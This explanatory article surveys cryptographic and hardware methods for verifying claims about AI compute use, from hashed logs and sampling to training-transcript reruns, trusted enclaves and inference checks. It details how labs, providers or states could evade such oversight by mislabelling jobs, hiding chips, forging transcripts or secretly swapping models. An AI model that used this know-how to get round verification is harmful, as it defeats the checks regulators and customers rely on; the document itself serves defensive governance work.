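# Cryptographic and hardware-security methods for verifying AI compute claims

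## Compute claims and the basic tools for checking them

AI compute verification means checking claims about how operators use the chips that train and run AI models. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. The companies and governments that operate them make claims to customers, regulators, investors and rival states, such as that a training run stayed under a legal threshold or that a customer's question went to the model the customer paid for. Outsiders can rarely check these claims directly because most of the evidence is model weights, training data and code, which operators want to keep secret. Methods for checking the claims without revealing this information come from cryptography, machine learning, trusted hardware and arms control.

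*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a detailed statement of this kind. A hypothetical AI company reports how it divided its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip for one hour). Capabilities research and development, meaning any work that helps make models more capable, took 64%. Serving customers took 19%, classifiers that watch for misuse took 4%, other research took 4%, and 7% of the capacity was idle. The remaining 2% also served customers, but the company later trained on the results, so it counts toward capabilities and brings that total to 66%. In a second version, the company has deliberately slowed down, and the total is 20%. A competitor considering its own slowdown would want to know whether the 20% figure is true.

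To produce such a figure, the company logs every job with its owner, chip type, running time, code and data. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and employees then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The company could lower the number by leaving jobs out of the log, mislabeling them, or running the sensitive experiments on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen worry especially about mislabeling and outside chips, because both can happen without anyone lying outright. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error near 6% even under heavy pressure to manipulate the figures.

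Cruder disclosures already exist. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Its IPO filing breaks down an $8.9 billion compute bill for half a year, less than a third of which went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company also plans to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk staff and to let them monitor such figures (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

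Access like that helps the evaluator more than it helps anyone else. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR saw confidential material and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of what it saw. Two rival states would struggle even to agree on an evaluator to trust.

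### What a claim can be about

The prover is the party that runs the computation and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim without trusting the prover. In the example, the AI company is the prover, and an auditor or a competitor is the verifier.

The company's 64% is a claim about an amount, as is the statement that a training run used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Claims about location matter mainly because the United States restricts where advanced AI chips may go, and an exporter may want evidence that a shipment is still in the country named on the paperwork. Other claims concern the identity of a model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives the example of a claim that the model running on a set of chips is the specific one that passed certain safety tests. A customer who pays for a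 large model and suspects that the answers come from a small one also wants to know which model is running.

Amodo's article also contains a claim about the type of work, that the chips are doing inference (running a finished model to get answers) and no training. Proposals for checking this claim limit the data that can flow between chips. "No training" is also a negative claim, and negative claims are the hardest to check. When a company says that a certain job ran, the verifier can examine its code, inputs and output, but a job left out of the log gives the verifier nothing to examine. To confirm that nothing else ran, the verifier has to account for all the chips and all the hours. In Dean and Larsen's example, even the 7% of chips logged as idle would need checking, because some may be busy. For a company with a million chips, that is 70,000 chips.

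Checking a compute claim involves two tasks. The first is to check the declared workloads, the computations that the prover says it ran. The second is to establish coverage, the assurance that nothing else ran, which some authors call completeness. Financial auditors have two similar tasks. They can trace a recorded sale to its invoice, but they need other evidence, such as a stock count, to detect a sale that was never recorded. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also separates the two tasks and argues that coverage matters for nearly every rule on AI development, including rules that never mention compute. For example, if companies agreed to wait some weeks before using a new model for their own research, a company could break the agreement by using chips that the auditors cannot see or by sending the research through another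 company's public service.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides coverage further into two parts: accounting for all activity in the data centres the verifier knows about, and making sure there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work. Even a perfect device inside a known data centre can't help with the second part, which depends on chip sales records, satellite images and intelligence agencies.

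### What the chips compute

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output. Inference is running forward passes with fixed weights.

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its error. Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 2, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 3, the forward pass gives 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so a slightly larger weight makes the error smaller. A training step moves the weight a little way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18, and the output rises to 6.54. A real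 training step updates all the weights at once using a batch of many examples, and a training run is a long sequence of such steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a verifier who has the weights at one point, the code and the next batches of data can, in principle, repeat the next steps.

### Fixing the records in advance

A log is poor evidence if the prover can rewrite it after learning which entries the verifier wants to see. Cryptographic hash functions solve this part of the problem. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash.

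A company can send the hash of its log to an auditor now and keep the log itself. If it later produces a doctored log, that log's hash will not match the one the auditor holds. A short value that fixes data now without revealing it yet, so that someone can check it later, is called a commitment. If a record has only a few plausible contents, the auditor could hash each of them and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to every record before hashing it and reveals the string only when it reveals the record.

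To open a single hash of a whole log, the prover must show the whole log. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, lets the prover open one record at a time. With four records, A to D, the prover hashes each record, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into one value, the root. The prover sends only the root to the verifier. To open record C later, the prover sends C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one sent earlier. A, B and D stay private. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the log. Opening one record in a log of a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all.

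A commitment stops a company from changing its account after questions arise, but it doesn't make the records true. The company can commit to a false log as easily as to an honest one, or leave a few jobs out of an otherwise honest log.

### How many records to check

Checking every record is usually too expensive, since a check may mean running part of the job again. Random sampling does surprisingly well. Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false. A record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws k records independently, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

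1 − (1 − f)^k.

For f = 0.1% and a 99% chance of detection, 0.999^k must fall to 0.01. That gives k = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or about 4,600 checks. If 1% of the records are false, 459 checks are enough, and if 10% are false, 44. The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 4,600 checks are enough for a million records or a billion. The method works poorly when false records are very rare. If exactly one record in a log of a million is false, the verifier must check 990,000 different records to have a 99% chance of finding it.

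Job records differ greatly in size, and the one false entry could be the largest training run of the year. A verifier should therefore draw records in proportion to the compute they used, so that f becomes the false share of compute. Dean and Larsen adopt this for part of their scheme. Each report would describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. By the formula, if a tenth of the compute used by these projects is mislabelled, one report has a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project. If a hundredth is mislabelled, the chance is 26%. But a year of fortnightly reports contains 780 draws, so if a company mislabelled 1% of that compute all year, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be more than 99.9%.

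Those odds assume that an auditor will recognise a mislabelled project when they see it. If a check exposes a false record only with probability d, f in the formula becomes f × d, so a check that works half the time doubles the number of records to check. The sample must also be unpredictable and drawn after the commitment, or the prover will correct only the records that the verifier will open. Sampling tests only the records in the log, so it does not help verify coverage.

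Whether a 26% chance of detection is enough depends on the prover. Cryptographers often design for an opponent who will try anything regardless of the consequences. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described a milder one, the covert adversary, who cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. A listed company with auditors and regulators may well fit that description. If a prover would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if caught, cheating is worthwhile only while the chance of detection is below G / (G + L). If L is nine times G, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a state may expect a decisive military advantage from one secret training run and think it can survive the scandal. Its gain may then exceed any penalty that others can credibly threaten, so the verifier needs to be almost certain of catching it.

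### When honest reruns disagree

The obvious way to check a record is to run the job again and compare the results, but repeated runs of the same AI job often give slightly different numbers even when the record is accurate. Computers store fractions and large numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

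Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI work, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 after each addition. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, although both calculations follow the format's rules.

Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format than this, which reduces the discrepancies but doesn't remove them. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units and then combines the partial sums. The order of addition can change with the chip model, the software version, the number of chips, or how many other users' requests the system is handling at once. During training, the differences from one step feed into the next and can grow over a long run.

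Small differences between runs prevent a verifier from checking a commitment simply by rerunning the computation and comparing hashes. A hash changes completely when a single bit of its input does, so the hash of an honest rerun may look no more like the original than the hash of a forgery. The verifier can try to reproduce the order of operations exactly, which requires matching software and often matching chips, and may slow the computation. Alternatively, it can accept results within a tolerance, but this gives a dishonest prover some room to cheat, and how much must be determined by experiment.

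### From a 2020 paper to a diplomatic demand

The research programme goes back to April 2020, when Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that AI developers should go beyond stating good intentions and make claims specific enough for others to check. Their proposals included security features for AI chips and a trial in which a laboratory would measure the compute used by one project in great detail.

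The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Brundage also co-authored, is much more concrete about an international setting. They propose six largely independent layers of verification for rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. The first layer is security features inside the chips, including trusted execution environments, which shield code and data from the machine's owner. The second and third are devices outside the chips. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared workloads. Analog sensors, such as power meters, estimate how much computing took place so that the verifier can check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

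According to Baker and colleagues, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect the chip features and outside devices to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. No full version of the technical layers exists. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, but it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The case for combining layers is strongest where their weaknesses differ. For example, an engineer who helped fit out a secret data centre can reveal it, while a network tap in a declared data centre cannot.

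Demand for such tools rose sharply in 2026. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI research. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. By 29 July more than 1,200 AI workers had signed (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines what the United States and China could check about each other. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, treats the three as complementary, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

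Compute is attractive partly for practical reasons, since chips are physical objects that draw power and take up space. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Compute is easier to measure than the capability of the resulting models, which is what people worry about, but it has become a less reliable guide to that capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute and predicted its abilities fairly well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes how later training stages and synthetic data have since weakened that relation. Better algorithms weaken it further. Epoch AI's *A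 Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about fifteen months.

Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. A developer could therefore prove that a run stayed under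 the legal threshold and still have trained one of the strongest models in the world. Baker and colleagues had already warned that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not establish that the rule serves its purpose.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Claims about how a company divides all its chips, like the one in Dean and Larsen's example, therefore lose less of their usefulness than claims about the size of a single run.

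Smaller runs are also easier to hide. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours. That is 0.8% of a year's capacity for a company with a million such chips. If the run were logged under a false label, about 580 random checks, weighted by compute, would have a 99% chance of hitting it. A run of 10^25 operations takes up less than 0.1% of capacity and would require about 5,800 checks for the same chance.

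## Checking a training run from its saved checkpoints

Random checks of a job log can expose a training run that a company has mislabelled, but not one that it has left out. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed sampling the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Each AI chip would occasionally record part of the model it held. The chip's owner would have to produce the history of the training run behind every recording that an inspector found. Shavit designed the scheme for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or under a treaty, and treated the prover as a covert adversary.

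### From a chip's memory to a training history

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into shards and put one shard on each chip. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies the shard to the owner's storage. The chip keeps a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an owner who could predict them could load innocuous data onto the chip before each copy.

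An inspector later visits the data centre, or the owner ships the chip to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for physical damage. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its internal security, but most ways of doing so leave marks.

A shard alone doesn't show how big the model was or how long the developer had trained it, so the developer must also supply a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at successive points in training. A checkpoint often includes the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that many training algorithms keep for each weight. The verifier re-runs parts of the transcript to check that training leads to the shard recorded on the chip. If it does,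 the verifier can look up whatever the rule concerns, such as the total compute, the kind of data, or the finished model's score on a test. Small runs need transcripts too, because without them nobody can tell a shard of a small model from a shard of a large one.

The developer could keep the transcript hidden from the verifier. It would first send hashes of the contents, then load the originals into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster would check the originals against the hashes, re-run the chosen parts and report only whether they passed. Shavit expects that keeping such a cluster compatible with the developer's own hardware would be hard.

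### How many chips to inspect

Each inspection finds evidence of a forbidden run with a probability q, which is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run multiplied by the chance that such a chip has recorded a snapshot:

q = H / (aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))

H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the prover owns. Each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors come every Tm days. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) inspections during the run.

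At Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations a second for an H100, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the prover has 100,000 H100s, that is 0.314% of its chips. With one snapshot every ten days and a round of inspections every 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having recorded a snapshot. Multiplying the two percentages gives q = 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs to inspect ln 0.1 / ln 0.99702, or 771, chips a year, about 63 per round.

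| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The calculation assumes that the chips work at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is closer to normal practice, the middle run would occupy 785 chips and about 310 inspections would be enough. Another simplification favours the prover. Snapshots from before a run crosses the legal limit don't prove a violation, so the formula describes a run that continues to twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch runs at the limit can halve H, which doubles the number of inspections.

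The prover gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors visit more times during the run. Using more chips for less time raises the chance of detection. However, several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and the verifier would then have to treat them as one prover. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, assuming chips three times as fast as the H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

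Better algorithms make checking training runs harder. By Epoch AI's estimate, a compute limit meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by a factor of six each year, and the number of inspections would rise at the same rate even if nobody bought another chip.

### Re-running segments

An inspected chip is useful only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from a false one. Shavit took the basic method from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which developed it to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check the work of outside machines that contribute to a training run. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples went into each step. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded examples, and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance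 is below a set tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because rounding differences make honest reruns produce different results. Jia and colleagues measured this error on a small image classifier, ResNet-20, which they trained for 78,000 steps. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so an honest rerun ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Deterministic software settings cut the error to 0.569 but reduced speed and accuracy, and they did not help a larger network, ResNet-50. A verifier therefore has to restart from recorded checkpoints at intervals, even if it has enough compute to repeat the whole run. Checkpoints saved about once per pass through the data, which many developers keep anyway,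 kept the error well below 1.

Jia and colleagues also test whether the starting weights look random, because otherwise someone could take a finished model, train it a little further and claim to have done all the training. On average, ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one. To save compute, the verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, since a forger's errors should show up there. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much work as training the model.

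That argument was flawed, because passing the check did not prove that the claimed training had taken place. Shavit cites two papers from 2022, one by Rui Zhang and colleagues and one by Congyu Fang and colleagues, in which false transcripts passed the original check. Jia co-wrote the second. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes these weaknesses as "systemic" and says that fixing them properly depends on a better understanding of optimization, the mathematics of how training changes a model.

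The method must withstand a stronger adversary in arms control than in an ownership dispute. Someone who falsely claims to own a model has never seen the true training transcript and wants to spend less than the original training cost. A government hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript and might be willing to pay for the training twice. Shavit's scheme needs a protocol that is secure against such a government, and he left finding one as an open problem.

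### What later designs changed

If the verifier always checks the largest changes, the trainer can predict which segments will be re-run. The idea of choosing segments unpredictably is older than proof-of-learning. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the trainer commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle tree, and the verifier picks the segments afterwards. *SciCheck* (2026) applies this during training. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over that pass's checkpoints. The segments to check are then selected using a random value that did not exist before the root was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so it never stores more than one pass's worth of checkpoints plus the selected segments.

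In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested whether a verifier can choose steps at random while still concentrating on suspicious ones. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, by a cloud provider the customer doesn't trust. With ten purely random checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance of picking at least one of five falsified steps is only 23%. ReplayAudit therefore draws more of its sample from steps with unusual reported values. Xia and colleagues compared the time each method needed for an audit with at least a 90% chance of picking a falsified step. When the provider had altered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, ReplayAudit took 49% or 67% less time than purely random checks, depending on the setting. When the provider had skipped steps, it took 38% longer, because skipped steps rarely looked unusual. In runs of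 a 7-billion-parameter model, only 1 of 15 skipped steps fell into the suspicious group. A provider that wants to save money would be most likely to skip steps, so the case for purely random checks remains strong. The reported time savings are also optimistic, because the sample sizes were set with knowledge of where the falsified steps were.

Their more important result may be that they didn't need to allow for any numerical error. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same hardware and software, and matched every bit. This leaves a forger no margin of error to exploit. The result covers fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, which is much simpler to repeat than a run spread over thousands of chips.

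### Tying the transcript to its data

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the training steps follow from the stated data and starting weights. A prover that can choose these after the fact may be able to construct a false history. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that removes most of that freedom. The trainer hashes every training example, hashes the results together with one random number, and uses the final hash as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one example produces a completely different order. The trainer therefore has to choose its data before it can know what weights the model will have when it reaches any given example.

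The verifier must then check that the model was trained on the data in that order. Choi and colleagues found a way to do this with little compute, using the fact that language models briefly memorize the data they have just trained on. A passage's score is the model's average loss (its prediction error) on text held back from training, minus its loss on the passage. If the average is 3.2 and the loss on the passage is 3.0, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage and then slowly decline.

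This pattern appeared in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. False transcripts that joined two separate runs or contained invented checkpoints lacked the pattern. The test also detected when the trainer had left out data it claimed to have used, even when only 5% of a segment was missing. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

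Memorization tests can't find undeclared training data, because the verifier has no copy to test. A regulator would worry most about this case, for example if a developer hid a set of texts on cyberattacks. Re-running the segment exposes the hidden data. Adding 5% of undeclared code to one segment moved the weights measurably away from the result of training on the declared data. But reruns take a lot of compute, so the verifier has to find the right segments. A random sample of segments will catch undeclared data spread through much of the run, and a large amount in one place causes a visible jump in the weights. A modest amount in a few segments escapes both checks and may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

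The seed also requires the trainer to have the data before training on it. Reinforcement learning does not meet this requirement because the model's own attempts at a task become its training data. Choi and colleagues excluded it, and Shavit found no obvious way to extend prior commitment to it. Developers have since begun using reinforcement learning heavily in their most capable models, so the verification method now covers a smaller part of a frontier training run than it did in 2023.

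### Finding the first wrong step

If a verifier's rerun disagrees with the transcript, the developer may say that the verifier's cluster made the mistake. Repeating the whole run on a third machine would settle the dispute, but a binary search takes less computation. If two parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, their results must first differ at some step. To find it, they compare hashes of their states at the midpoint. If the hashes agree, the first difference lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. Repeating this comparison on the half that contains the difference narrows 1,024 steps to one in ten rounds. A referee then computes only that step to determine whether one party or both were wrong.

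*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to machine learning. A customer with little computing power gives the same job to two or more providers and acts as referee if their results differ. Hashing a large model takes time (about 15 seconds for 8 billion parameters on a laptop-class processor), so the providers do not hash every step. They compare, say, 20 checkpoints at once, repeat training within the first interval where they disagree, and compare 20 more. In a run of 8,000 steps, this narrows the search to 400 steps, then 20, then one. Each provider repeats only about 5% of its original work, but storing 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes.

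A single training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to recompute, so Verde divides it further. Each step is a network of basic operations such as matrix multiplications, and both providers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. Sometimes it can settle the dispute without recomputing the operation, for instance if one provider used the wrong operation or an input that doesn't match the agreed checkpoint. Otherwise it recomputes it, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

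These checks work only if honest providers get identical results, because a rounding difference would look like cheating. To prevent such differences, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library called RepOps. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum, and a GPU can compute different sums in parallel without affecting the results. RepOps still allows this, but it adds the terms within each sum in the same order on every chip.

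RepOps added 67% to the time to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a 40 GB Nvidia A100, compared with standard software, and 374% on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB A100 took 126% longer. Since two providers do the same job, the total GPU time is about 3.3 times that of an ordinary run for the 1-billion-parameter model on the A100, and about 4.5 times for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both RepOps and the standard software used 32-bit numbers in these measurements. Developers normally train in faster 16-bit formats, so the slowdown relative to normal practice would be larger. RepOps also runs on only one GPU at a time.

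Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee will accept one of the wrong answers. This method suits a customer who can choose among competing cloud companies, but a developer with a secret model will not give it to a competitor to check. In Shavit's setting, bisection would be more useful after the trusted cluster has re-run a segment and reached a different result. It could then identify the step that caused the disagreement, provided both sides had used matching arithmetic.

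### Checking a model the client may not see

The trusted cluster is the most awkward part of Shavit's plan, because two parties that distrust each other have to build it together. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that instead does the recomputation in a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises. It lets a customer check the fine-tuning of a proprietary model without seeing its weights. Such environments have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE splits the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps.

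During training, the provider hashes the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random. The protected environment loads each block, checks its contents against the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports to the customer only whether the results agree within a tolerance. The provider computes the hashes itself, but the output of one block is the input of the next. A false value therefore causes a mismatch in some block, unless the provider also falsifies the inputs behind it, back to the base model or the customer's data, whose hashes both sides fixed beforehand.

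With a simple training algorithm, AFTUNE lengthened training by 18–36% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, depending on block size. With AdamW, which is more common and has a larger optimizer state, the overhead for one Llama configuration rose from 21% to 33%. Storage is a bigger burden. For 2,048 training examples, that configuration produced 146 GB of records with the simple algorithm and 207 GB with AdamW. At the simple algorithm's rate, 100,000 examples would need about 7 TB.

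Checking is slow because it runs on ordinary processors. In the same configuration with the simple algorithm, one block takes about 48 seconds, and the 2,048 examples make 128 blocks. Checking them all in one protected environment would take around 100 minutes, for a job that took about one minute on the GPU. The provider can check blocks in parallel, and a sample is usually enough. If the provider skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. Tampering with 10% of the model's weights at a single step may affect only one block, in which case checking half the blocks gives only a 50% chance of catching it. In their tests, Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors, so the tolerance for rounding errors did not let them through. The method depends on the protected hardware being secure, and they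 do not consider attacks on it.

### Chips that nobody sampled

Even a perfect transcript covers only the declared run. Shavit notes that companies could voluntarily publish hashed transcripts and still have undisclosed models. His scheme relies on the snapshots, the inspections and a list of who owns every chip to cover undeclared runs.

Shavit thought such a list feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the required kind. Governments could count the chips as they left the factory and follow them to their owners. But owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that trustworthy snapshots require. Some chips would also need exemptions, because the same hardware runs climate models and firmware cannot easily distinguish that work from training a neural network. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to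 the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

In his example, the verifier accepts a 10% chance of missing the run even when every chip is listed in the directory. An unlisted chip is never inspected. The run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations needs about 800 H100s for a year at realistic speeds. If the prover keeps that many out of the directory, it can finish the run, and inspecting more of the listed chips will not reveal it.

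## Recomputing a model's outputs to check which model ran

Recomputation is simpler for inference than for training because the weights stay fixed and a verifier can check each answer separately. The prover claims that a specific model produced certain output tokens from certain inputs. It commits to the model's weights, then logs every prompt and answer with the settings used. The verifier later picks some answers at random, runs the committed model on the same prompts and compares the results.

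Customers of cloud providers have the most immediate use for such a check. A provider can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer bits), and the answers will usually still look fine. Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that suppressed the most likely tokens for weeks, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A state that has promised to run only approved models would face the same kind of check but have stronger reasons to defeat it.

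### From scores to tokens

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Always picking the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding, or decoding at temperature zero. Most services add some randomness instead. In a common method, the software draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "Paris" scores 5.0, "London" scores 4.6 and the temperature is 1. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.7, the totals are 5.1 and 5.3, and the software picks "London".

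The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A verifier who knows the seed adds the same 0.1 and 0.7 and should also get "London". Rounding errors could reverse the order only if the totals were nearly equal, say 5.299 and 5.300.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it. The prover had to run the model once for each new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole answer and can process it in a single forward pass, which typically handles three to five times as many tokens a second. The verifier also scores each position using the prover's own earlier tokens, so a discrepancy at one position does not carry over to later ones.

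Even honest runs of the same model often produce different outputs. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

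A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets the same bits every time. But a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which the user can't see. The same request can therefore produce different results.

### Allowing for small differences

A verifier can measure these discrepancies and accept small ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The last layer of a small Llama model produces 4,096 activations for each token. Rounding mostly disturbs the small activations, so the provider records only the 128 largest and their positions, once every 32 tokens. The provider encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens would take 262 KB.

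The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. Each activation is a floating-point number, stored as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Substituting another model caused at least 125, and secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. The test therefore produced no false alarms and missed none of these changes. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing the errors in their own experiments, so this result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on hardware they did not try. They also warn that customers might search for prompts that make an honest provider fail.

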